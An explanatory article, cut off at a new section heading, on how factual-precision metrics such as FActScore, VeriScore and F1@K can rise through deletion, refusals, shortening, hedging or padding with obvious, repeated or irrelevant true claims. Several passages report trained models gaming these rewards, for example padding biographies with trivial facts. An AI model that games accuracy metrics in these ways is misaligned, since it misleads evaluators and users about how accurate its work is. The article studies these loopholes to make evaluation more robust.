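# Whether hallucination corrections made during generation add accuracy or only remove content

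## How factual precision is scored and how it can rise without a correction

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. This loop is called decoding. The resulting text usually reads well but sometimes contains false or unfounded statements, called hallucinations. These are usually mixed in with accurate statements. For example, one sentence in a biography of a minor footballer can give the right club and the wrong birth year.

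A decoding-time intervention is any change to the text, the choice of tokens or the model's internal state while the model is producing its answer. One method may lower the probability of tokens that look like guesses, another may adjust the values passed between the network's layers, and a third may stop after each sentence, search the web and rewrite whatever the search doesn't support. Checking the draft right after it is finished makes little difference to readers, who see only the final text.

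An intervention can do only a few things to a claim. Suppose a draft contains the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868". The city is right, but the year should be 1867. The intervention can keep the wrong year or correct it by substituting a true claim of comparable detail. It can delete the year and leave only Warsaw, or make it vaguer ("in the 1860s"), which is called abstraction. It can also hedge by writing "probably in 1868", which marks the year as uncertain but leaves it in place.

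Only the correction gives the reader Curie's birth year, but the deletion and the vaguer wording can also raise the score that most of these methods report, and sometimes the hedge can too. The same five things can happen to true claims, because no method can identify false claims with certainty. A filter that deletes doubtful sentences will also delete some true ones.

### Splitting, checking and averaging

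Much of this work uses FActScore, a three-step measure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FACTSCORE* for long answers that mix true and false statements.

The scorer first splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The Curie sentence yields two, one for the place and one for the year. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit because they often mix supported and unsupported information. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected from ChatGPT, 40% of sentences did so, and the average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information.

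A person or model then compares each claim with a chosen body of evidence and marks it as supported or not. The original study used English Wikipedia, so its labels show whether Wikipedia supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The final score is the share of supported claims in each answer, averaged over all answers.

Min and colleagues first did this by hand. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages and paid freelancers about $4 a biography to split the text into claims and label them. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. The annotators also had a third label, "irrelevant", for claims that had nothing to do with the person, and these claims stay in the denominator. They lowered PerplexityAI's score most, since it tended to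 copy search results wholesale: 14.8% of its claims were labelled "irrelevant" and 11.1% "not supported". Without the irrelevant claims, its score would be about 85%. A filter that removes off-topic sentences, which few readers would miss, therefore raises FActScore.

At four dollars a biography, human scoring is too expensive for routine use, so the team automated it. InstructGPT splits each biography into claims, a retrieval program fetches Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a second model judges whether the claim is true or false. When the checker was chosen to suit each system being scored, the automatic average fell within two points of the human one, but the best checker varied by system. With ChatGPT as the checker, ChatGPT's own biographies scored 65.1%, compared with 58.3% from human annotators.

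The code repository for Min (2023) lists scores for twelve models under the two recommended checkers. On the same biographies, GPT-4 scores 73.1% with one checker and 59.9% with the other. The two checkers rank the models in nearly the same order, but a five-point gain claimed for an intervention is reliable only if the same splitter and checker scored the text before and after.

The automatic check can also mark true claims as errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies. FActScore's checker matched their majority verdict on only 69.97% of the claims, and the paper attributes most of the gap to the checker's reliance on a single Wikipedia page. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty includes the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's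 Advocate*. The film's page confirms this, but Flaherty's page doesn't, so the claim counts as an error.

"Unsupported" is thus a wider category than "false". For *VERISCORE*, a later metric that takes its evidence from Google Search, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had annotators label 320 claims by hand. The search results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for nearly all the rest. Song and colleagues then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one unsupported class, as most metrics do in effect. A filter that deletes whatever a search fails to confirm will score very well on such a metric, even though some of what it deletes will be true.

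Splitting can also distort the score. The formula gives every claim equal weight, so a sentence counts for more when the splitter gets more claims out of it. Song and colleagues looked at the output of SAFE, a 2024 checker that borrows FActScore's splitting prompt. From one text about Longwood House, SAFE had extracted four claims, the last of which implies the other three: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

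A paragraph can be false even when each claim in it is supported. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, prompted a Llama 2 chat model for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The answer combined the swimmer's birth year with the other man's year of death as if they belonged to one person. Wikipedia supports every claim in the answer, so its FActScore is 100%. When Chiang and Lee regrouped the claims by the person a reader would take them to describe, scores fell by 8% to 16% for the models that mixed people up. A rewriter that searches for a name and inserts a fact about the wrong namesake makes the answer worse, but may well raise its score.

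### Answers that decline

FActScore averages only over prompts to which the model responds, so a refusal such as "I could not find any information about this person" does not lower the score. Min and colleagues note that ChatGPT and PerplexityAI often declined to answer and that this presumably helped their precision.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much refusals can raise the score. InstructGPT answered 99.5% of the prompts, PerplexityAI 90.7% and ChatGPT 85.8%. If a refusal counted as zero, ChatGPT's score would fall from 58.3% to 50.0%, PerplexityAI's from 71.5% to 64.9% and InstructGPT's from 42.5% to 42.3%. ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT would shrink from about 16 points to about 8. This is only an illustration, since zero is a harsh score for an honest "I don't know". But an intervention that turns the hardest prompts into refusals can raise a model's score by several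 points without changing any claim in the remaining answers.

In Min's code, automatic refusal detection is off by default, and the generic detector looks only for answers that begin with "I'm sorry" or contain the words "provide more". A refusal phrased any other way goes to the splitter like any other text. If the splitter finds no claims in it, the code drops the answer from the average. If it finds some, such as "little information is available about him", the checker judges them.

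Other metrics handle empty answers differently. VeriScore gives them a zero. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), a study of automated reports on phone evidence, marks a rate as "not applicable" when there are no claims to divide by. Human scorers can also get empty answers wrong. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, the original hand-scoring recorded three, one, one and one verdicts for four runs that had produced no answer, and all the measurements had to start again with a new procedure.

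### Precision, the supported-claim count and a shortcut between them

Write N for the number of claims in an answer and S for the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is then P = S / N, and S by itself is the supported-claim count. (Some papers use N for the unsupported claims alone, which makes their formulas look different: precision there is S / (S + N).) These quantities show how each treatment of one false claim enters the score:

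| Treatment of the false claim | "born in 1868" becomes | S | N | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | born in 1868 | same | same | same |
| Correct | born in 1867 | +1 | same | up |
| Delete | (nothing) | same | −1 | up |
| Make vaguer | born in the 1860s | +1 | same | up |
| Hedge | probably born in 1868 | same or +1 | same | same or up |

Factual precision (P) can rise whether a false claim is corrected or deleted. The number of supported claims (S) rises when the claim is corrected but not when it is deleted. S also rises when a false claim is replaced with a vaguer true one, because "born in the 1860s" counts as one supported claim, just as "born in 1867" does.

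Min and colleagues warned from the outset of the first of these problems, that a model may score higher by writing fewer facts. They recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims per answer alongside FActScore. Papers that follow this advice rarely print S, but readers can estimate it by multiplying the average score by the average number of claims: S ≈ P × N.

The repository's table shows that a model can have lower factual precision and still produce more supported claims. With ChatGPT as the checker, Alpaca 65B scores 55.6% and Vicuna 13B, another open model from spring 2023, scores 46.6%. But an Alpaca biography averages 17.1 claims and a Vicuna biography 50.9. Multiplying precision by length gives about 9.5 supported and 7.6 unsupported claims for Alpaca, and about 23.7 supported and 27.2 unsupported for Vicuna. Vicuna also declined 23% of the prompts. If those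 refusals count as zero claims, it averages about 18 supported and 21 unsupported claims per prompt, which is still nearly twice as many supported claims as Alpaca. Which output is better depends on what the reader wants the claims for, and precision alone doesn't show this trade-off.

Multiplying the published average precision by the published average length can misstate the number of supported claims per answer, because the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the products. Suppose one answer has 9 supported claims out of 10 and another has 25 out of 50. Their precisions are 90% and 50%, which average 70%, and their average length is 30 claims, so the estimate is 21 supported claims per answer. The true average is (9 + 25) / 2 = 17. If the short answer instead had 5 supported claims out of 10 and the long one 45 out of 50, the published averages and the estimate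 would be the same, but the true average would be 25.

The error is the covariance between precision and length across the answers. If the model writes long, accurate biographies of famous people and short, poor ones of obscure people, the shortcut underestimates S. If the long answers are long because the model padded them with guesses, it overestimates S. The published averages don't show which is the case, and per-answer averaging is common. For instance, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports each of its factuality figures as a mean over individual responses. The forensic study instead computed each model's rates from pooled counts. Pooled precision in the example above is 34 / 60, or 57%, and multiplying it by the average length gives exactly 17. When only per-answer averages are available, P × N is accurate enough to tell 9 supported claims from 18, but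 I would not trust it to detect a difference of one or two.

### The length penalty

The formula in the FActScore paper has no term for length, but the released code does. Min's scoring function multiplies each answer's precision by a factor that depends on the number of claims N and a constant, gamma, with a default value of 10:

factor = 1 if N > 10, and exp(1 − 10/N) if N ≤ 10

At exactly ten claims the exponent is zero and the factor is 1, so the penalty begins at nine. The factor is 0.89 for nine claims, 0.78 for eight, 0.37 for five and 0.02 for two. The program also returns the score without the penalty, and setting gamma to 0 turns the penalty off.

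According to the documentation, ten claims correspond to about two sentences, and the penalty usually wouldn't change the ranking of systems unless one of them consistently writes overly short answers. The penalty therefore guards only loosely against one-line answers. The human-written biographies in the study averaged 29 claims and GPT-4's averaged 60.8, so an intervention could delete five in every six of GPT-4's claims before the factor dropped below 1. The factor also depends only on the number of claims, so ten unsupported claims avoid the penalty just as ten supported ones do.

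### F1@K

A stricter remedy is to score completeness as well. For a long answer this is hard, and *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives the usual reason: in most cases nobody can list every claim that an ideal answer should contain. Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE, got around this in 2024 by replacing the list with a number. K is the number of supported claims beyond which the user no longer cares about getting more. Recall up to K is

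R = min(S / K, 1)

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and that recall:

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

The harmonic mean is close to the lower of its two inputs, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall. When S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K). Each supported claim increases the numerator, and every claim, supported or not, increases the denominator. The constant K in the denominator penalizes short answers.

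Song and colleagues chose to set K, for each domain, to the median number of claims across the answers of all the models under comparison, so they did not have to guess what users want. (Their printed formula for S already divides by the number of claims, which would make precision divide by it twice, but their text makes clear that S is a plain count.) The median depends on which answers are compared. If one full draft is compared with several shortened versions of it, K drops to the number of claims in the shortened ones.

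F1@K also doesn't depend on which claims are present. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and so became queen. A count of supported claims can't detect that omission. Some later metrics, such as the one in *Beyond Precision* (2026), compare the answer with a reference set of facts drawn from retrieved documents. Other work scores truth jointly with informativeness or plots the error rate against the share of claims that remain.

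### One draft, a filter and a corrector

Suppose a draft has 20 claims, of which 15 are supported, so its precision is 75%. A filter leaves 10 claims, of which 9 are supported, while a corrector leaves 20 claims, of which 18 are supported. Both raise precision to 90%.

| | Draft | After the filter | After the corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, N | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Supported claims, S | 15 | 9 | 18 |
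| Unsupported claims | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Precision, P | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Length-penalty factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FActScore with the penalty | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| F1@20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F1@10 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The filter and the corrector each raise precision by 15 points, but the filter's answer has half as many supported claims as the corrector's, and fewer than the original draft. The two interventions would look equally good in a paper that reported only precision.

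The length penalty doesn't affect this score because the filtered answer has exactly ten claims. If the filter also removed the last unsupported claim, all nine remaining claims would be supported, but the score would fall from 90% to 89.5% because the penalty multiplies the score of a nine-claim answer by 0.895. The penalty would therefore lower the score for removing a false claim, even though it had no effect when the filter removed six true ones.

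F1@20 does separate the filter from the corrector, since the filter's score drops to 0.60, below the draft's, and the corrector's rises to 0.90. But this depends on K. At K = 10 the filtered answer beats the draft, 0.90 to 0.86, because a reader who wants only ten facts loses little when the filter removes some. The draft and the filtered answer tie at K = 11, and the draft is ahead at any larger K. Interpreting an F1@K score requires knowing K and whether it is close to the length of the answers before the intervention.

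The filter deleted 4 of the draft's 5 unsupported claims and 6 of its 15 supported ones. More than half of the deletions were mistakes, but precision still rose by 15 points. Precision rises whenever the supported share of the deleted claims, here 60%, is lower than the supported share of the whole draft, here 75%. When the draft is more precise, a larger share of the deletions can be mistakes and precision will still rise.

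*We Fixed the Scorer First* makes the same point about code review, where a pipeline drops candidate findings before a programmer sees them. Precision rises if the pipeline tends to drop wrong findings and falls if it mostly drops correct ones, but in neither case does it show how many correct findings were lost. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reports that a model trained to prefer the shortest of its candidate answers made very few claims and still had poor FActScore precision. Presumably the training shortened the answers without regard to which claims were wrong.

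F1@K is harder to raise by deletion than precision is. By the simplified formula, a filter improves the score only if the supported share of the deleted claims is below S / (N + K), which is half the draft's F1@K. For the draft above, with K = 20, that threshold is 37.5%. Since 60% of the claims the filter deleted were supported, it lowers the score.

A filter that meets this threshold will also raise F1@K without correcting anything. A perfect filter, for example, would remove only the five unsupported claims, raising precision to 100% and F1@20 from 0.75 to 0.86 while S stays at 15. The answer would improve because it no longer includes five doubtful statements, but it would contain no true claim that the draft lacked. The corrector with its two remaining errors scores higher on F1@20 and lower on precision, so which answer is better depends on how much harm an error does. A rise in F1@K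 therefore rules out the crudest kind of cutting, but S is needed to show whether anything became more accurate.

### When the counts agree and the answers differ

S also doesn't show what kind of changes a corrector made. The corrector in the table went from 15 supported claims to 18 with N unchanged. It may have replaced three wrong claims with equally detailed right ones, repaired all five errors but introduced errors into two claims that were true in the draft, or changed three precise wrong dates into vague right ones. All three cases produce the same N, S, P and F1@K.

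Hedges are even harder to score, because the metric's definition doesn't settle how to handle them. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) defines a hedge as wording by which speakers express a low level of commitment to their claim, such as "sometimes" or "approximately". Suppose the draft's claim becomes "Curie was probably born in 1868". If the splitter drops "probably" when it extracts the atomic claim, the checker receives the original false statement and the score doesn't change. If the word remains, the checker has to judge whether the evidence supports a claim of probability, and a lenient checker might count it as supported.

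The rubric in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) grades from 1 to 5 how far the evidence bears against a claim's main point. It explicitly treats hedges as part of the claim's wording, so "often" or "likely" determines how much the evidence has to show, and exceptions don't count against a claim that isn't stated as universal. That seems a sensible way to read a careful sentence, but it means an intervention can improve its score by adding "often" and "likely" throughout a draft without telling the reader anything new about the facts.

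Tracking individual claims would solve this problem, but it takes more labour, and even careful studies tend to merge the categories that matter most here. *DealsFlow* (2026), which tests a system that writes start-up reports for venture capital investors, comes close to separating them. Two reviewers checked 240 cited claims in 20 reports and sorted the 29 repairs by type: 12 qualified an overstated or partly supported claim, 8 removed or replaced an unsupported one, 6 added a material issue that the report had missed, and 3 fixed a citation. The count shows real additions, but because it groups removals with replacements, it doesn't show how many of the eight unsupported claims were replaced with accurate ones and how many were only deleted.

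To test an intervention, evaluators run the same splitter and checker on the answers before and after it, and report precision (P), the number of claims (N) and the number of supported claims (S) for both, with refusals included. They then record whether each changed claim was corrected, deleted, made vaguer or hedged, with separate tallies for claims that were true in the draft and claims that were false. If P rises while S stays flat or falls, the gain came from removal. If S rises while N holds steady, the gain came from corrections or vaguer wording, and someone has to read the claims to find out which.

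## Raising the score with no correction at all: shorter answers and obvious facts

Comparing precision and supported claims before and after an intervention shows where a gain came from. To judge the size of the gain, an evaluator also needs to know how far the score moves without any correction. Two experiments give an idea of this. In one, GPT-4o wrote about the same subjects at several lengths. In the other, small models were trained to write biographies out of obvious or repeated statements.

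### Asking for fewer words

Zhao and colleagues ran the length experiment with their own scorer, BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), because FActScore's checker had rejected so many true claims. Like FActScore, BAFE first checks each atomic claim against a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support a claim, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the claim so that it makes sense alone (for example, replacing "the film" with its title), turns it into a single Google query and checks it against the top five results. A claim counts as an error only if it fails both checks.

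On the 786 human-labelled claims, BAFE matched the human majority 89.3% of the time. SAFE, which runs five searches per claim and takes four times as long, matched it 84.5% of the time. BAFE is wrong about one claim in nine, which is a lot for a study that measures differences of a few points. Most of those mistakes should affect short and long answers alike. But when the team reviewed 50 claims on which the human raters had disagreed, 61% were subjective statements or questions of how strictly to read a claim, such as whether Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt". Long answers probably contain more such claims.

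In the experiment, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) wrote biographies of the 183 people from the FActScore study and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus and the Palace of Versailles. Every prompt included instructions to be comprehensive and give only accurate information. Only the requested length changed, from 100 to 500 words in steps of 100.

Precision on the biographies was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. Asking for a 100-word biography instead of a 500-word one therefore raises precision by about four points without adding to the model's knowledge.

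The study plots precision against word count and not against the number of claims, so any supported count rests on an assumption. If every hundred words of biography held 20 claims, the counts would be roughly these:

| Requested words | Precision | Claims (assumed) | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.5% | 20 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 92.2% | 40 | 36.9 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 90.5% | 100 | 90.5 | 9.5 |

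The 500-word biography has about 72 more supported claims than the 100-word one, and about 8 more errors. Their F1@20 scores are nearly equal, at 0.950 for the long answer and 0.945 for the short one, but the long answer scores much higher for any larger K.

The table also suggests that the model doesn't get steadily worse as it writes. About 18 of the 20 claims added in the second hundred words are supported (90%), as are about 54 of the 60 in the last three hundred (89%). Most of the drop comes right after a very safe opening. These figures assume 20 claims per hundred words, but another measurement in the study shows a similar pattern. In biographies of default length, precision was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all the sentences after the first.

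### Why the longer answers are less precise

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations, all on biographies.

One is error propagation: a model that has written something false goes on to write more falsehoods that fit it. To look for this, the team turned each biography into a string of zeros (supported claims) and ones (unsupported claims) and computed its autocorrelation, which measures whether errors tend to come a fixed number of claims apart:

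r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the value for claim t, x̄ is the average over the biography, and k is the distance between the two claims. The numerator sums over every pair of claims k apart, and the denominator sums over every claim. If an error made errors more likely far beyond the next claim, r_k would stay positive as k grew. For GPT-4o it was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero beyond that. The pattern was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, though Llama's value for neighbouring claims was slightly higher, at 0.18. An error makes an error in the next claim slightly more likely but has almost no effect on later claims.

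The team then had a model falsify a detail in the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o continue from the altered sentence. The first sentence's precision fell from 97.1% to 83.0%. The second sentence's precision fell by only half a percentage point, and precision over all the later text rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

That small rise is an example of a gain without a correction. The biographies that continued from a falsified sentence had an average of 58.6 claims after it, compared with 60.4 in the originals. Multiplying by precision gives about 53.4 supported claims instead of 54.8. The difference is too small to trust with this shortcut, but it is not an increase. In one biography, of the Cleveland radio host Mike Trivisonno, the altered opening moved him to Cincinnati, and the continuation left out his birth date. The original gave the wrong date, so leaving it out raised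 the new version's precision.

A second explanation is that a model makes more mistakes the more text it has already written. In a test of this, GPT-4o wrote a section of 100 to 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career. BAFE scored only the career section. The length of the first section made almost no difference to the career section's precision, which went from 92.50% to 92.26% as the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, and from 92.49% to 92.79% as the personal-life section grew from about 150 to 450.

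Zhao and colleagues favour fact exhaustion as the explanation. A model can fill a short answer with the facts it recalls most reliably, but a longer answer has to include details it is less likely to get right. They tested this by keeping the total at 800 words, half on each of two topics, and changing whether each answer covered one topic or both. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote 200 words on each topic in a single answer, then did so again with the topics in the opposite order. Covering both topics in each answer raised precision from 86.0% to 88.3% for this pair, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life.

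This supports the idea, but the two-topic condition produces two 200-word accounts of the same early life. They presumably share many facts, so some easy claims count twice. The result shows that 200 words on a topic are more accurate than 400, as exhaustion predicts, but the 800 words in that condition may well contain fewer distinct facts.

The sample answers about Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, give conflicting dates as they get longer and the well-known facts run out. The 100-word answer puts his start as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh in February 2010, while the 200-word answer gives 2009, which the raters' evidence doesn't support. The shorter versions put his appointment to the Jammu and Kashmir High Court in 1997, the 400-word version on 7 March 1994, and the 500-word version on 7 July 2000. The longer versions also add more and more sentences about his integrity and dedication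 to justice.

### Whether length matters for other models

The length curves come from one model that is now two years old, and the method works only with models that can hit a requested word count. Later findings only partly match these results.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that answer from retrieved documents, comes closest to a replication. It found that concise answers scored higher than verbose ones on faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. In a rerun with 50 questions per setting and GPT-5.1 as the judge, it removed the part of each score that answer length predicted, and the verbose answers then scored higher. The sample is small, but this means the concise answers' apparent advantage was an effect of length.

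*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on financial tasks, gives a counterexample. When its answers from the model Kimi K3 are sorted into four groups by number of claims, the share of unconfirmed claims stays between 3.6% and 4.6% in every group. A system that looks up its figures is less likely to run out of them. But the share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rises from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most. Length alone could produce this rise. If 4% of claims fail independently, an answer with 14 claims has a 43% chance of containing an error, and one with 41 claims has an 81% chance. A method can therefore raise its share of error-free answers by shortening them, even where longer answers are no less precise.

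*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) complicates the explanation. It tested several models on the same facts, asked for one at a time and then together in one long request. Almost all the models were more accurate on the single questions. In the long answers, accuracy fell for facts requested later, and errors tended to follow errors. This looks like the propagation that Zhao and colleagues found to be weak. But a model writing a biography can skip a detail it hasn't learned, while a model given a list of facts to provide has to attempt each one. Most of these models also got only 30% to 50% of the facts right, so there were far more errors to carry over.

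Asking for a set length can change an answer in ways that have little to do with length. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, a prompt asking for a set length and structure cut the hallucination rate from 83.6% to 12.3% in one instruction-tuned model and from 72.8% to 14.8% in another. In a base model, which doesn't follow such instructions, the rate fell only from 92.9% to 90.4%. A fair baseline therefore needs the same prompt and the same answer length as the intervention.

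An intervention should beat the same model writing an answer of the same length. Suppose a filter cuts GPT-4o's 500-word biographies to 200 words and precision rises from 90.5% to 93%. A paper would report a gain of 2.5 points, but GPT-4o gets 92.2% when asked for 200 words, so the filter accounts for at most 0.8 points of that gain. The Chain-of-Verification study, covered in the next section, includes a clipping check with the same purpose.

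This comparison is essential when answers are very short. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for improving factuality and scored all of them with VeriScore. A method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the original model. But its answers were only about one sentence long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with the original model's 12.0. On a set of general questions, many of FAITH's answers contained no claims. Scoring those answers as zeros gave FAITH a precision of 10.1%. Leaving them out gave it 78.1%, above the original model's 61.8%.

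### Saying the obvious, many times

Shortened answers at least contain informative facts, but Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that a model can score well with hardly any. It can state things that are true of nearly anyone, such as that the person exists, breathes and has a name. Or it can repeatedly paraphrase the one fact it is surest of. In one of their examples, the only content of a twenty-sentence biography of the actress Kalki Koechlin is that she is Indian. The splitter treats each sentence separately, so every paraphrase becomes another supported claim.

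Padding of this kind can also hide errors. The draft from the previous section has 20 claims, 15 of them supported. Falsifying eight of the supported claims lowers precision from 75% to 35%. Appending 32 statements like "she was a person" and "she had a career" then brings the answer to 52 claims, 39 of them supported, and restores precision to 75%. Compared with the original draft, the supported-claim count has risen from 15 to 39 and F1@20 from 0.75 to 0.86. F1@K holds up fairly well against deletion, but neither it nor a length penalty detects these errors.

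Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 falsify about half of the supported claims in clean biographies, then appended sentences from models trained to write padding. With fewer than ten added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher on FActScore than the clean ones.

### How Core selects claims

Core sits between the splitter and the checker. It selects the most informative set of claims in which none repeats another and passes only those to the checker, which works as before.

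For each claim i, let x_i be 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if it doesn't, and let w_i be the claim's weight. Core solves this problem:

maximize Σ w_i x_i

subject to Σ p_i x_i ≤ 0, and x_i + x_j ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or j entails i

The rule about pairs removes repetition. If one claim implies another, Core can keep only one of them, so twenty paraphrases of "she is Indian" become a single claim. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another checks the pairs.

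The other constraint guards against splitters that invent claims the answer never made. The evaluator chooses p, the minimum share of kept claims that must follow from the sentences they came from. Each claim has a number p_i, which is p − 1 if the claim follows from its sentence and p if it doesn't. The constraint requires these numbers to sum to no more than zero over the kept claims. If Core keeps m claims and f of them follow, the sum is pm − f, so the constraint is the same as requiring f/m ≥ p.

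The weights decide which claims are worth keeping. The evaluator first writes a list of "bleached" claims, which are true of almost anything in the domain. For biographies it includes "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". The weight of a claim c is then its surprisal given that list H:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

A claim with probability 0.99 given that X is a person has a weight of 0.01 (with natural logarithms), and one with probability 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. In practice a second model estimates the probability of c from each bleached claim separately, and Core uses the lowest resulting weight. Core also subtracts a small constant from every weight, so that a claim the list already implies ends up below zero and drops out. (An extra safeguard in the appendix is meant to catch implied claims that the probability model misses. As printed, its formula does the reverse and zeroes the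 weight of everything else, but the text makes the intention clear.)

Surprisal weights also determine which version of a claim Core keeps. From a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, a splitter may extract that he was a pilot, that he was the command module pilot, and that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969. Core could keep any one of these if they had equal weights, but with surprisal weights it keeps the last, which is the least likely to be true by chance.

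When a splitter divides a claim in two, Core keeps the undivided claim if its probability is lower than the product of the parts' probabilities. This stops a model from raising its score by listing every alternative. If an answer claims that a coin lands both heads and tails, a splitter might extract "heads" and "tails" as separate claims. One of them must be right, so precision would be 50%. The combined claim is impossible, so Core selects it and the answer scores zero.

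### How far the scores fall

To produce the padded biographies, Jiang and colleagues wrote a few examples of each trick, prompted Mistral 7B to generate many more, and trained both Mistral and GPT-2 on the results. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 that contains very little information about most of the 112 people in the test.

| Writer of the biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
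| Mistral, ordinary answers | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained on obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained on obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 beats ordinary Mistral by 28 points by stating obvious facts. Repetition works less well for GPT-2, presumably because a model has to produce one true fact before it can repeat it. Core removes nearly all of GPT-2's score but lowers ordinary Mistral's by only about four points. The same pattern held with SAFE as the scorer and for questions about culture, geography and medicine. Core's side effect on ordinary answers was largest for the medical questions, where Mistral's score fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, so scores with Core aren't comparable with scores without it.

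Core depends on the models that judge entailment and probability. Swapping the entailment model made little difference, with correlations of at least 0.98 between the resulting scores. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the filter stops every kind of padding. Core also still measures only precision, so an answer with one surprising true claim scores 100% however much it leaves out. It therefore does not penalize the short answers that Zhao and colleagues studied. To guard against both padding and short answers, an evaluator has to count the claims that survive the filter.

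### Padding without an attacker

Jiang and colleagues deliberately tried to fool the metric, but the same behaviour also appears when researchers are only trying to make a model more factual. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023), a model rewarded only for factual statements began to repeat itself. When the researchers also rewarded varied wording, the model left its explanations unfinished.

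Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used claim counts to measure the effect in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several rewards and scored the resulting models with VeriScore on six sets of questions. They also measured a "win rate", which is how often GPT-4o judged a trained model's answer more helpful than the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
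|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The third row would be an excellent result by the test at the end of the previous section, with precision up by almost 30 points and the supported count up by more than 60%. But the judge preferred the original model's answers nearly two times in three, and when Chen and colleagues read the outputs, they found many true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and listed correct facts about immigration law. Surprisal alone wouldn't catch this, because a fact about visa rules isn't obvious from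 "Leon Wildes is a person". To catch it, Core needs an optional extra weight, which is zero for any claim whose source sentence is off topic.

A reward for relevance fixed most of the problem, but precision was about six points lower than in the third row, with nine fewer supported claims. It is less clear how much of the remaining gain is reliable. When Amatya and colleagues retrained this method with a tenth of the original training steps, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9, so at that scale the small gain came with lost content. They also found that the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer.

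Irrelevant claims are common even in answers from models not trained for factuality. Zhao and colleagues left a relevance check out of BAFE because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers. When Amatya and colleagues added one to VeriScore, the precision of the Llama model without factuality training dropped from 35.1% to 28.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 49.1% on general questions. Its supported count on the general questions fell from 19.9 to 15.9, a loss of about a fifth.

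A filter like this also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The drops are therefore upper bounds. The count of supported claims is too high before filtering and too low after it, so a study of an intervention should report both counts.

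## Checking a draft and rewriting it: Chain-of-Verification and Ever

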